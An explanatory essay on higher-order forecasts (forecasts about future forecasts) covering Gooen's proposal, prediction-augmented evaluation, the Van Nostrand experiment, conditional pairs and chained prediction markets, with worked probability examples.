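# Higher-order forecasts: Ozzie Gooen's proposal to forecast future forecasts

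## What a higher-order forecast is and what Gooen expects from it

A higher-order forecast is a forecast about another forecast. If the ordinary forecast is about who will win an election, a higher-order forecast could be about the probability forecasters will give a candidate a month from now, or about how overconfident those forecasters are. Ozzie Gooen (2024) named and defined the idea in *Higher-Order Forecasts*, a short conceptual piece posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 May. The piece reports no experiment, but it groups under one heading several things that forecasters had been doing separately for years.

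Forecasting platforms are websites where many people make numerical forecasts of future events. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and combines them into an aggregate called the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Manifold is a prediction market where users bet a virtual currency called mana, and the price of a bet that an event will happen serves as the aggregate probability. Manifold's users also write the questions and generally settle them. According to the critical essay *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, this allows Manifold to have many more questions than comparable sites.

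Once the answer to a question is known, someone has to declare it officially. Forecasters call this step resolution, and a platform can't pay out bets or score forecasts until it happens. A scoring rule turns a forecast and a resolution into a number. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is proper, meaning that someone who believes the probability is 70% does best on average by saying 70%.

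Gooen started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build software for researchers who have to estimate uncertain things. Its projects included Foretold, a forecasting platform; Squiggle, a programming language for probabilistic estimates; and Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts on other sites. It also maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers. In 2026 he left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* sets out a plan for the institute to keep Guesstimate and Squiggle running but do no new research, so other people would have to do any further work on higher-order forecasts.

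### The definition and its loose edges

Gooen defines an Nth-order forecast as a forecast about forecasts of order N−1. The facts themselves, the ground truth, are order zero. One of his examples for each order, lightly reworded:

- Order zero: Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election.
- Order one: the chance that Donald Trump will win the 2024 election.
- Order two: the probability Manifold would show for a Republican victory in 2028, one month after someone posted the question with a subsidy of 100,000 mana to attract traders.
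- Order three: how valuable all the forecasts were on the question "how many forecasts will the question about 2024 US GDP receive?"

The Manifold example fits the definition exactly, because its answer is a probability that forecasters produce. Some of Gooen's other examples fit less well. For instance, he also counts as second-order the question of how many forecasts the GDP question will receive in total, but the count doesn't depend on what the forecasters predict. Somebody with the site's user statistics could predict it well without having a view of the economy.

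His order-three example has the same problem and a second one, since nobody can resolve a question about how valuable some forecasts were without first choosing a measure of value. A question about the correlation between a first-order forecast and a second-order one has no order under the strict wording. These problems do the idea little harm, but they matter to anyone counting real examples, because a generous reading includes almost any question about a forecasting site. The core case is a question about the value that a forecast will have at a stated time.

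Gooen considered other names for higher-order forecasts. One was "derivatives", the finance term for markets about markets, but he thought people would take it to refer only to markets. He had previously used "meta-forecasts" but dropped it because it gives no easy way to number the layers. He thought "higher-layer" was a less precise version of "higher-order".

Gooen kept the comparison with derivatives, though, and most of his argument rests on it. A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as an option to buy a share at a fixed price next June. Gooen credits derivatives with making pricing more efficient, moving risk to people willing to bear it, and letting traders express views on how assets relate. He expects higher-order forecasts to bring similar benefits to forecasting platforms and to grow from a niche idea into a key component of them.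 The benefit for risk carries over poorly, because firms buy derivatives to protect themselves against losses, and hardly anyone holds a position in mana or Metaculus points that needs protecting. The comparison is more convincing for the benefits that involve information, which are better pricing and a way to express views on how things relate.

Gooen names five benefits. Forecasters could earn rewards for estimating how overconfident or badly calibrated other forecasts are. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so a person whose 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time is overconfident. Forecasters could also predict how much information a question would yield, which would help a platform decide where to direct effort. They could reveal links between events by predicting how the forecasts on two questions will move together. Information could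 be combined faster, because forecasts may change much more often than the events they are about. Finally, higher-order forecasts could run on existing platforms, which already handle large numbers of questions.

He is fairly candid about the difficulties. If the ordinary forecasts are noisy or badly calibrated, whatever sits on top of them is worth less. Extra layers make a system harder to take part in, to interpret and to keep stable. A platform also needs a substantial stock of ordinary questions before anyone can usefully ask about them. (Manipulation is not on his list; a commenter raised it.)

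Gooen's worry about bad underlying forecasts conflates noise, which makes second-order forecasting harder, with steady bias, which makes it easier. A second-order question resolves to the crowd's forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. If a crowd reliably overrates incumbents by ten points, a second-order forecaster who knows this can score very well by predicting the mistake, but readers who wanted to know about the election still get a biased forecast.

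### What a forecast of a forecast can add

Suppose someone asks a forecaster, who puts event X at 40% today, what probability she will give it in a month. If she is coherent, her possible answers must average 40%. Were she to expect 50% on average, she would already have grounds for thinking X likelier than 40%, and ought to say 50% now. In symbols, let $p_0$ be her probability given what she knows today and $P_1$ her probability given what she will know in a month. The law of iterated expectations then gives

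$$E[P_1] = p_0.$$

She may be sure that news is coming, but she can't expect it to move her forecast in a known direction. The rule assumes that she forgets nothing and updates on new evidence as probability theory requires.

Ben Millwood described the market version of this in a comment on Gooen's post. If traders expect a price to rise next week, they buy now to sell then, which raises the price now. Millwood added that the market must be reasonably liquid, so that traders can sell without waiting for it to resolve.

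Suppose event B has a 25% chance of happening. X has a 70% chance if B happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't, so today's forecast for X is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, or 40%. Assuming no other news, there is a 25% chance that the forecast for X will be 70% just after B resolves and a 75% chance that it will be 30%. This is the second-order forecast. Its mean is 40%, the same as today's forecast, so the mean adds no new information.

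The spread does add something. The variance of the future forecast is

$$0.25 \times (0.7-0.4)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.3-0.4)^2 = 0.03.$$

This is also the expected gain in accuracy from learning B. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability $p$ expects a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. At 40% that comes to 0.24. After B resolves she will be at either 70% or 30%, and at both of those her expected score is 0.21. Learning B saves her 0.03. The two figures agree for any coherent forecaster, because

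$$p_0(1-p_0) - E[P_1(1-P_1)] = E[P_1^2] - p_0^2 = \mathrm{Var}(P_1).$$

Gooen's hope of ranking questions by their value therefore has a definite meaning, at least when the aim is an accurate forecast of X. If a rival event C would move the probability of X to 45% or 35% with equal chances, the variance is 0.0025, and B is worth twelve times as much. The derivatives analogy is strongest here. The price of a share option depends heavily on how far the share price is likely to move, and traders infer expected volatility from option prices. A second-order forecast would similarly show how far a probability is likely to move.

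The 0.03 is the value of *learning* B, while Gooen's question is about the value of *forecasting* it, which is normally smaller. Suppose a month of good forecasting would move B from 25% to either 5% or 45%, with equal chances. X would then go to 32% or 48%, and the gain would be 0.0064, about a fifth as much. A gain in accuracy also isn't always useful. If someone will buy insurance against X only if its chance exceeds 50%, learning B has a one in four chance of changing her decision. If her threshold is 80%, learning B never changes her decision, although the Brier gain is the same.

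Aggregate forecasts need not obey the rule about averages. A community prediction is a median of forecasts that people made at different times, so a user who has just seen news may be able to tell that the median will move as others update. The mean of a second-order forecast is then informative as a correction to the current median.

A small case of this occurred on Manifold, where a user called CDBiddulph ran a market on whether any bot could trade at a profit across 1,000 randomly selected Manifold questions. In a companion market, traders predicted the main market's price in later weeks. At one point the main market traded at 68% while the companion implied a price of 71% in two weeks. On another occasion the companion implied a rise of 4 to 7 percentage points between one week ahead and three weeks ahead. CDBiddulph announced "free money" and said traders should either buy in the main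 market or bet the companion down. This illustrates Millwood's argument, and it also shows that the two prices don't line up until someone trades on the difference. The main market eventually resolved NO, after a bot built on Anthropic's Claude lost 24 mana. Someone who correctly forecast a rise from 68% to 71% would therefore have been predicting that traders would move further from the right answer.

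### Conditional questions are first-order

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens, and is easy to mistake for a second-order forecast. Metaculus has offered conditional forecasts since February 2023 in a format it calls the conditional pair. A pair links two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Users forecast the child once assuming that the parent resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. In the example from *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion in market value by 2025. The Metaculus community gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not.

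When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch whose condition was not met, and nobody receives a score on it. The other branch stays open until the child resolves, then takes the child's answer and counts like any other question. Annulment is the only fair treatment, since nobody can observe what Alphabet would have been worth if Bing had done better. But it gives forecasters less reason to work on an unlikely branch. If the parent has a 25% chance of resolving yes, forecasts on the "if yes" branch are scored only one time in four. Metaculus later allowed the child to be a quantity, forecast with a full probability distribution, though the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

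A pair of conditional forecasts might give X a 70% chance if B happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Both are first-order forecasts, because they resolve on whether X happens. The question "What will the forecast for X be on 1 June, if B has happened by then?" is second-order, because it resolves to the figure shown on a web page that day. A coherent forecaster expects that figure to average 70%, but other news by June might move it to 62% or 81%, and a crowd that has been slow to notice B might still be at 45%. The second-order question also resolves on 1 June even if X stays open for another decade, while the conditional question can't resolve until X does.

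Conditional pairs weaken the case for second-order questions. Three ordinary forecasts (25% for B, 70% and 30% for X) were enough to calculate the 0.03, so a platform can estimate what a question about a single named event is worth without asking anyone to forecast a forecast. In the Bing example, the branches were only 12 points apart, so the variance could not exceed 0.0036 whatever Bing's chances were. On the community's own numbers, Bing's market share was a minor clue to Alphabet's value.

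Metaculus pointed out at the launch that two people can give the same forecasts for the parent and the child and still disagree about how they are linked. A forecaster who puts B at 25% and X at 40% but thinks them unrelated would answer 40% on both branches, since she doesn't consider B evidence about X. A gap between the branches does not show that the parent causes the child, because something else may drive both. A second-order question can add the effect of all the news, including news that nobody has thought to name. If the forecast for X is as likely to be at 20% next month as at 60%, it is worth watching, even if no one can list the events that would move it.

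### What people have tried

Gooen's post lists five Manifold questions as early examples. One was CDBiddulph's market on bots, which depended on a bot's trading profit. Another was about the ranking of Manifold's top traders in 2024. A third was whether Manifold's accuracy would improve if it began allowing real-money withdrawals. The fourth was whether "Manifold's P(Doom) by 2050", the probability its users give to catastrophe, was currently between 10% and 90%, to be settled by a poll. The last was whether Manifold would forecast the 2024 US election more accurately than real-money markets did. Another Manifold question has nearly the same title but names Polymarket as the real-money rival. Its author planned to settle it by comparing prices across the primaries, the presidency, both houses of Congress and certain swing states, and kept a tracking spreadsheet.

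None of the five is a forecast of what another forecast will be on a future date. The question about catastrophe comes closest, but it is about a present opinion. The others are about profit, rank or accuracy, which depend on events as well as on what forecasters say. They count as higher-order only on the generous reading. Gooen lists the main market but not CDBiddulph's companion market, which is a better example of a higher-order forecast.

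Metaculus users were asking such questions well before the name existed. In January 2018, one question was whether the Metaculus prediction, a separate aggregate that takes account of forecasters' track records, would come within 5% of the community prediction for that same question. Forty-five people took part, the community settled on 28%, and the answer was No (Metaculus, 2018). Another question was whether the community prediction would beat the Metaculus prediction over a round of questions. It drew 42 forecasters, who put the chance at 54%, and it resolved Yes. A later question, on how much better one aggregate would score than the other over a year, drew 17 (Metaculus, 2022). These small numbers suggest that few people enjoy this kind of forecasting, though they don't show that higher-order questions fail.

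Manifold's *How many traders will this market get?* is a real example of the kind that stretches the definition. Users bet on how many traders the market itself would have by the end of 2024, so each new bettor raised the number being forecast. When it had 28 traders, the favourite was the range from 51 to 75, at 35%.

Correlation between questions has had more sustained attention, mostly from Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user. He commented under Gooen's post that a small competition he had run on Manifold in 2023 "tries to capture exactly this" idea of bringing relationships to the surface. Bailey's *More Combinatorial Arbitrage Networks* (2026) describes a related design. Before the 2024 election, he had set up markets that combined swing-state results, electoral-vote counts and the overall winner, so that a trader who saw inconsistent prices could profit by bringing them into line. He now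 proposes, among others, a single market whose outcomes combine both parties' nominees with the winning party. Its prices would have to be consistent with those in separate markets on each nomination and on the winner. They would also be relevant to conditional markets on who would win if nominated, which might interest primary voters. The drawback is that every outcome needs traders, and the number of outcomes grows as *m* × *n* with *m* candidates in one party and *n* in the other.

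Bailey calls these derivative markets, but they resolve on events, so in Gooen's terms they are first-order. In the example of B and X, the chance that both happen is 17.5%, and the correlation between the two events is about 0.35. The correlation between the two forecasts when B resolves is 1, because the forecast for X rises to 70% if the forecast for B jumps to 100%, and drops to 30% if it falls to 0%. Gooen's own example also concerns a correlation between forecasts, in this case how far those for US GDP in 2024 and 2025 will correlate over the coming year. A high answer could mean that the two years' growth is closely linked, or only that the same news moves both forecasts. Bailey's kind of market would be more useful to somebody who wants to know about the economy itself.

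A much purer second-order question appears in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a long list of items that users bet on separately. One item is "Metaculus will predict AGI before 2030". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The item comes true if the estimate on a particular Metaculus question falls before 2030 at any point in 2026, whether or not AGI actually arrives by then. On 24 December 2025 the estimate was May 2033, so it had to move more than three years earlier during 2026. The same list has an item on the creator's probability of doom at the end of the year, which stood at 25% on 27 December 2025. Asking what a named person will forecast on a named date is the simplest form of second-order question, and Gustavo Lacerda had suggested it under Gooen's post. It closely resembles questions that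 resolve to an evaluator's judgment.

The words "at any point" make the AGI item harder to forecast than a question about the estimate on 31 December. It resembles a one-touch option in finance, which pays if a price reaches a set level even briefly, so a single burst of excitement on Metaculus would be enough. The rule about averages also doesn't determine where the estimate should go, because it covers probabilities and means, while Metaculus aggregates by medians, and a median date can drift in a predictable direction. If a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen in any month, given that it hasn't happened yet, her median date moves one day later for every day that passes without it. A bettor who expected a quiet 2026 should therefore have expected the Metaculus date to move a little later, away from 2030.

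## Forecasting what a trusted evaluator will conclude

In November 2018, more than five years before he named higher-order forecasts, Gooen proposed a way to deal with the shortage of good evaluators. A researcher may be excellent at judging scientific papers, but there are far more papers than she can read. Gooen suggested that other people predict her verdicts, which he called prediction-augmented evaluation. Her verdict resolves the question, so forecasters can address questions that no public record settles, such as how good a paper is.

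### The 2018 design

In Gooen's example, a reviewer called Samantha scores papers from 1 to 10 by a long and careful procedure. Forecasters get a batch of 100 papers and a month to predict her score for each one, giving a probability for every possible score. At the end of the month, the organisers draw ten papers at random for Samantha to review, and the forecasters earn money according to how well they predicted her scores. For the other 90 papers, the aggregate forecast stands in for her review.

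The forecasters must not know in advance which ten papers she will review. Otherwise they would work on those ten and guess the rest, and their scores on the ten would not reflect the quality of the other 90 forecasts. A random draw gives every paper the same 10% chance of counting. It also makes the ten a fair sample, so after a few batches outsiders can estimate how accurate the unchecked forecasts are.

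But random sampling weakens the incentive to work on any single paper. Suppose an extra hour on a paper would raise a forecaster's payment by $2 if Samantha reviews it. If the chance of review is 10%, the hour raises the forecaster's expected payment by only 20 cents. The organisers can restore the incentive by paying ten times as much for each reviewed paper, which costs the same in total as paying the lower rate on all 100. The forecaster's income then depends more on luck, because only ten papers determine it.

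Gooen calls the main benefit "scaling", meaning that the forecasters cover many more items than the judge could, and sooner. The judge can also be much more thorough. In his example, a reviewer could spend 40 hours on each of ten selected papers instead of the usual four hours on each of 100, for the same total of 400 hours.

Gooen calls improvements to the judge's own work "amplification". Forecasters might write up evidence that saves Samantha time or changes her mind. Gooen expected this to matter much less than scaling, at least early on. He also saw a danger in it, because forecasters who learn which arguments she likes could mislead her.

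He also considered letting the judge choose which forecasts to challenge. She would waste less time on easy cases, but forecasters would concentrate on the papers they expected her to pick, and the checked papers would no longer represent the rest. A better variant selects papers at random but gives important ones a higher chance. For long-running schemes, Gooen preferred an organisation to a single judge, because an individual may well be unavailable years later.

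### Hanson's future historians

By coincidence, the economist Robin Hanson published a similar idea a day after Gooen. His *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018) proposes betting on how historians will rank today's scientific papers. Each paper would have a small chance of being reviewed in, say, 30 years. Historians would rank the selected papers against others of their time, considering how important, true and novel each one was, and how influential it would have been with more attention. Traders would buy assets that pay according to a paper's rank if historians review it. They could sell these assets before the review, and journals could consult the prices when choosing what to publish.

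Both designs use random selection to spread a little expert judgment over many items. Hanson relies on markets, but Gooen doubted that they would work for thousands of items, because trading takes more effort per question than stating a probability.

Hanson did more to guard against the evaluators being wrong. In his proposal, several groups of historians would work independently, using different approaches, and the median of their rankings would be the final result. There would be perhaps a one-in-three chance that later historians would re-examine their work, and those later historians would face the same check. The historians would also know things nobody knows today, such as which claims held up. Samantha has no such advantage if she reviews a paper a month after the forecasters read it.

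As a modest first step, Hanson suggested hiring historians to rank random scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago and checking how much the rankings vary between teams. If two competent teams often disagree, even a perfect forecast of one team's ranking is a weak guide to a paper's merit.

### The Van Nostrand experiment

A team that included Gooen tried his design on Foretold and published the work on 19 December 2019. Part 1 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* discusses the project's aims and difficulties, and Part 2 gives the results. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who writes "epistemic spot checks", blog posts that test a book's reliability by checking some of its claims.

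Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She rated each claim's importance to the book and spent three minutes on a first estimate, which the team called her prior. Nineteen forecasters, recruited through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting experiments, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim.

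For most claims, Van Nostrand's conclusion was a probability distribution, from 0% to 100%, for how confident she would be in the claim if she did another ten hours of research. She was therefore forecasting her own future belief, and the forecasters were predicting that forecast, so strictly this was a third-order exercise.

Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them. Because each claim had an 80% chance of being checked, forecasters had nearly the full incentive to try on all of them. The experiment therefore showed whether people could predict her conclusions, but it hardly tested whether they would keep working if she checked only one claim in ten.

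The team measured accuracy with a version of the logarithmic score. In its simplest form, this is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, which fits the team's illustrations, certainty in the right answer scores 0, a probability of one half scores −1 and a quarter scores −2. Higher scores are better, and there is no lower limit, so the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. A forecast that is a distribution scores badly if it puts little weight on the judge's answer.

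The 19 forecasters' aggregate averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute priors averaged around −4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5%. The team later recruited a group of online crowdworkers, who also scored around −4.

The gap's apparent size may come partly from the width of the distributions. A hasty estimate can have a sensible centre and still score very badly because it is too narrow. The team suggested that most of the forecasters' contribution might have come from adding uncertainty, and Part 1 notes that mixing the predictions with a flat distribution would have improved them. A useful extra comparison would have been Van Nostrand's priors widened by a fixed rule, which needs no forecasters.

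The sample was also tiny. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups of forecasters overlapped for roughly 80–90% of the experiment. The team had already run two smaller trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, in which the aggregate predicted the evaluations poorly. The one success is encouraging mainly because it came from the largest of the three trials.

### What the forecasts cost

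The team estimated that an aggregate forecast from the 19 people cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of everyone's time but not the organisers'. To measure the benefit, it treated the mean of her final distribution as the true answer and compared two improvements over her prior. In symbols, with $S$ for the score against that answer,

$$\text{value ratio} = \frac{S(\text{aggregate}) - S(\text{prior})}{S(\text{her final distribution}) - S(\text{prior})}.$$

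A ratio of 100% would mean that the forecasters improved on the prior as much as Van Nostrand's own research did. The team estimated the forecasters' benefit per unit of cost at about 73% of hers, which implies a value ratio of about 87%. The crowdworkers' value ratio was negative, meaning that their average answers were worse than her three-minute guesses.

These ratios favor the judge because they treat her own conclusion as the truth, but they help show when the design makes sense. Van Nostrand would need 75 hours to research 100 claims. If forecasters covered every claim and she checked ten, she would need only 7.5 hours, but the total cost would be 130% of the cost of using her alone, and the answers would be somewhat worse. That is worth paying for only if she doesn't have the 75 hours. If the judge's time were ten times as expensive and the forecasters did equally well, the total would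 fall to 22% of the cost of using the judge alone. Gooen made a similar point in the comments on Part 1, where he described Van Nostrand's time as fairly cheap compared with that of other people the method might serve.

Nineteen forecasters may also have been too many, since most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. If costs were evenly spread, two forecasters would have cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. But the first person to predict was often one of the best, which an organiser can't count on. Later forecasters could also see the current aggregate and may have stayed close to it.

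Average accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter most. Part 1 gives the example of a venture capitalist whose crowd of forecasters always predicts that she won't invest. The crowd is right 99 times out of 100, but the one it gets wrong is the company that would have made most of her money.

### Problems with the experiment

The team acknowledged that the experiment was loose and preferred to call it an exploration. It had not planned a comparison group and added the crowdworkers only after the main experiment had ended. The crowdworkers put in less effort, and the team hadn't told them that Van Nostrand would be the judge, so their poor score can't show how much forecasting skill helped.

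The only judge, Van Nostrand, didn't work independently of the forecasters. Before researching a claim, she read their comments, from which the team had removed explicit predictions and general opinions but not sources or factual arguments. For the claim about Britain's legal climate, she saw a comment about how the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had strengthened merchants, but not the commenter's view that the claim was probably true. She informally estimated that the comments saved her between nothing and an hour per question. Using them was amplification in Gooen's sense, but it also meant that forecasters had chosen some of the evidence behind the verdicts they were predicting. The team proposed rerunning the experiment with a judge who sees no comments and questions that have known answers.

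A commenter on Part 1 asked why anyone should prefer this arrangement to hiring researchers and paying them for work that looks good. Checking research is usually much easier than doing it. An employer can also reward a clear explanation, or an argument that she herself is biased, whereas a forecaster earns nothing for being right about something the judge fails to find. Gooen replied that forecasters can see the aggregate forecast and learn from each other, and that a standard process produces accuracy statistics that organisers can use to improve the process. He conceded that forecasting is less flexible and would probably be relatively expensive in the short term.

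### Cheaper judges

Van Nostrand took hours to produce eight verdicts, but other people have tried evaluators that take almost no effort. Sempere (2020), in *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*, asked ten forecasters to predict how many upvotes 20 possible projects would receive if he wrote them up online. He carried out eight and published five. The forecasters predicted an average of about 46 upvotes for those five, which actually received about 30. They ranked the projects fairly well, since the two with the highest forecasts also received the most upvotes, but five projects are too few to establish much.

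Upvotes are easy to count but are a crude measure of value. When Sempere rated 25 random forum posts himself, upvotes accounted for only about 27% of the variation in his ratings. He concluded that he should have used several judges and a scoring rubric. His plan for choosing projects also differed from Gooen's. He meant to carry out the two with the highest forecasts, two random ones and two of his own choice. One participant entered high forecasts for the projects he or she wanted done, which would not have affected a purely random draw.

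Manifold has hosted larger versions. It opened a market on each entry in a contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran to find new causes, as *Forum ranking system prototype* describes. More recently, the discussion site LessWrong has used a bot to open a market on every post that reaches 100 karma, its measure of net upvotes. Traders bet on whether the post will be among the roughly 50 that users later choose as the best of its year. According to *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents*, each market starts at 14%, about the average chance for such posts, and many attract no traders. Even obituaries and April Fools' jokes stayed at 14% until someone bet against them. A correct bet on a post earned about ten cents' worth of mana. Writing thousands of questions is now easy, but a market without traders gives only the base rate, so Gooen's scaling depends on somebody looking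 at each item.

### Does the judge need to know more than the forecasters?

A judge also costs less if she does less research, and *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* argues that she can do less. Gooen imagines people forecasting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about a policy's effect on GDP. Suppose the forecasters are calibrated and put everything they know in the comments. By the rule about averages, they can't expect further research by the judge to move her verdict in a particular direction. The prospect of such research therefore shouldn't change their forecasts, but the research would make their payments depend more on luck. Gooen concludes that the judge need only gather roughly the information the forecasters had and check that their forecasts were reasonably calibrated. He accepts that extra research may be useful for other reasons.

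The rule does apply here, but a judge who knows only what the forecasters knew will have trouble checking their calibration. Suppose they give 80% to each of 20 historical claims, and only 12 of the claims are true. A judge who reads the same books and reasons the same way will also say 80% each time, so the forecasters will look excellent. A judge who researches the claims until she knows the answers will find that 12 are true, not the 16 that the forecasts implied, and will see that the forecasters were overconfident.

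The argument also treats the forecasters' information as fixed, but what they find out depends partly on what they expect the judge to do. If a forecaster suspects that the standard histories have copied an error from one another, she could spend a day in an archive checking. That day is wasted if the judge will read only the standard histories, unless a comment persuades the judge. And a forecaster whose pay depends on beating the others has a reason not to share what she found.

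Another commenter on Part 1 raised a version of this problem about the Van Nostrand experiment. Van Nostrand and the 19 forecasters came from overlapping communities and might, for example, share a habit of distrusting conventional wisdom. Some of the forecasters' success would then come from making the same mistakes she did. The commenter guessed that this explained only a small part of the result. Gooen answered that he didn't claim the method got much closer to the truth, and that mistakes shared by a whole society are very hard to escape.

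The team checked Van Nostrand's consistency. She spent another three hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. Her answers barely changed, which is good evidence that she wasn't answering haphazardly, but she would also have been consistent if she had made the same mistake twice.

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite predictive, but forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects. The experiments revealed this bias because they supplied information the forecasters didn't have. A panel of similar researchers, judging only from the study plans, might well have shared the optimism and marked the forecasts as accurate.

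Quick evaluation could still be enough for most items if an independent judge occasionally investigated a few in much greater depth. To choose which ones, Part 1 suggests asking forecasters for their own view as well as their prediction of the judge's. Someone who predicts the judge accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. A commenter pointed out that such a person may instead be clinging to a belief for other reasons, such as loyalty to a group. More research into the disputed claims could show which explanation is right, but the judge would have to go beyond what the forecasters already knew.

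## Using later forecasts in place of a distant outcome

If a question is about 2050, forecasters must wait decades to find out how well they did. If they bet money, the wait also costs them what they could have earned elsewhere. In his 2023 blog post *Iterative Prediction Markets*, Jonathan Mann imagines a market on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. Suppose the market puts the chance at 10%, so a NO contract, which pays $1 if nobody makes the discovery, costs 90 cents. Over six and a half years, the 10-cent profit comes to only about 1.6% a year. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay at most 77.5 cents for the contract, even if she were certain to win. The market could therefore show a 22% chance of something that every trader considers impossible.

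This lock-up problem pulls prices towards 50%. At a price of 10%, someone betting on YES ties up 10 cents per contract, while someone betting on NO ties up 90. So when the price is low, the people who would push it lower give up the most interest, and when it is high, the people who would push it higher do. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) credits Antweiler with working out this mechanism in 2012. In 2013, Page and Clemen found a matching pattern in more than 500,000 trades on the prediction market Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before resolution but clearly biased when resolution was far off.

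### Chained forecasts

In a comment under Gooen's post, a reader named Sanjay suggested splitting a long-range forecast into a chain of short ones. This year's forecasters would predict next year's forecast, next year's would predict the forecast a year later, and so on until 2050, when the last question would resolve to what happened. Gooen hadn't mentioned this use, but he agreed that it was very important and suggested calling it a "progressive" forecast. Bolton Bailey then pointed readers to Mann's earlier proposal for "iterative markets", which is much the same idea. Mann also wanted software to create each market in the chain automatically, perhaps every 30 days.

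A chain of prediction markets can give a probability today for a distant event if each market pays out the price of the next one. For example, the question might be whether the first roll of a six-sided die in 2030 will be a six. The 2030 market should open at 16.7%. The 2029 market pays out that price, so its contracts are worth 16.7 cents, and the same is true of every earlier market. By the rule about averages, each market should show the same probability as the next one unless news arrives in between.

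Each of Mann's links instead resolves on whether the next market leans towards YES or NO 30 days after it opens. One of the post's commenters used the die to show that this makes an event with one chance in six look impossible. Everyone knows the 2030 market will lean NO, so the 2029 market trades near zero, and so does every market before it.

A single question about which side of 50% a forecast will be on can still be useful. In the earlier example, the forecast for X is 40% and has a 25% chance of jumping to 70%, so a market on whether it will exceed 50% should trade at 25%. But a second market on whether the first market's price will exceed 50% would trade near zero. Each market added in this way moves the answer closer to 0% or 100%.

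Paying the next price avoids the rounding, but it doesn't solve the lock-up problem. Suppose a trader buys NO at 90 cents in the first link. If next year's price is still 90 cents, she gets 90 cents back and earns nothing, even if she is right about faster-than-light travel. She profits only if other traders correct the price within the year, and they have the same problem until the final link, which pays the full dollar. If everyone demands a 4% annual return, each year's price must be about 4% below the next year's, so the price six and a half years out is 77.5 cents, the same as without the chain. The commenter with the die similarly argued that traders should expect the price of NO to climb a little each year until it reaches 100% in 2030.

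The commenter's solution was to denominate the bets in mana payable in 2030. Stakes and winnings would then be due on the same date, so neither side would lose anything extra by waiting. Paying interest on open bets has a similar effect. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, have done this since October 2024 and September 2025 respectively.

Too few long markets have resolved since then to show whether interest helps, so Maresca simulated markets with large language models as traders. He compared a wait of four days with one of two years, with and without interest, and gave the traders the same information each time. The longer wait added a pricing error of 0.72 percentage points, far less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found in real markets. Interest removed about 83% of the effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the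 market from 17% to 62%. Simulated traders may be more rational than people, so the small error is weak evidence that locking up money hardly matters. The effect of interest is more convincing, because interest compensates traders for having their money locked up, which is the cause of the problem.

Chains make more sense on a platform like Metaculus, where a forecast doesn't tie up money. A forecaster there would otherwise get no feedback or reward until 2050, but a chain would give her a score every year.

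### Resale and manipulation

Ben Millwood objected that liquid markets already do what a chain is meant to do, because traders can buy now and sell later. In an illiquid market, a trader has little reason to expect next year's price to match the true probability, so she can't count on profiting from a link that pays that price.

This objection is mostly right for betting markets. A link does guarantee the trader a payment at next year's price, whereas in a thin market her own selling would push the price down. But other people can also easily move the price in a thin market.

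Conditional markets are an exception, because a second market can add something that resale can't. Suppose voters want to know which party would be better for economic growth. Scott Alexander's column *Mantic Monday* (2026) gives an example with a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election. Oil would raise growth under either party, and would also raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Growth would be 3 percentage points higher under the Democrats in either case:

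| | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| No oil | 5% | 2% |
| Oil | 10% | 7% |
| Conditional markets today | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Expected price on election eve | 6.25% | 3.25% |

Today's conditional markets show a gap of only 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is a sign that someone has found oil. To fix this, Alexander proposes a second pair of markets, each of which pays the price that one of the conditional markets has on the day before the election. By then traders will know whether anyone has found oil, so the gap will be 3 points either way, and today's traders should expect 3 points.

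A trader can't get the same result by buying a conditional contract and reselling it, since the platform cancels the trades if the named party loses. The second market pays out whichever party wins. Some bias can remain, because voters may respond to something that traders still don't know on election eve. The second market also relies on good prices in both conditional markets, including the one for a party almost certain to lose.

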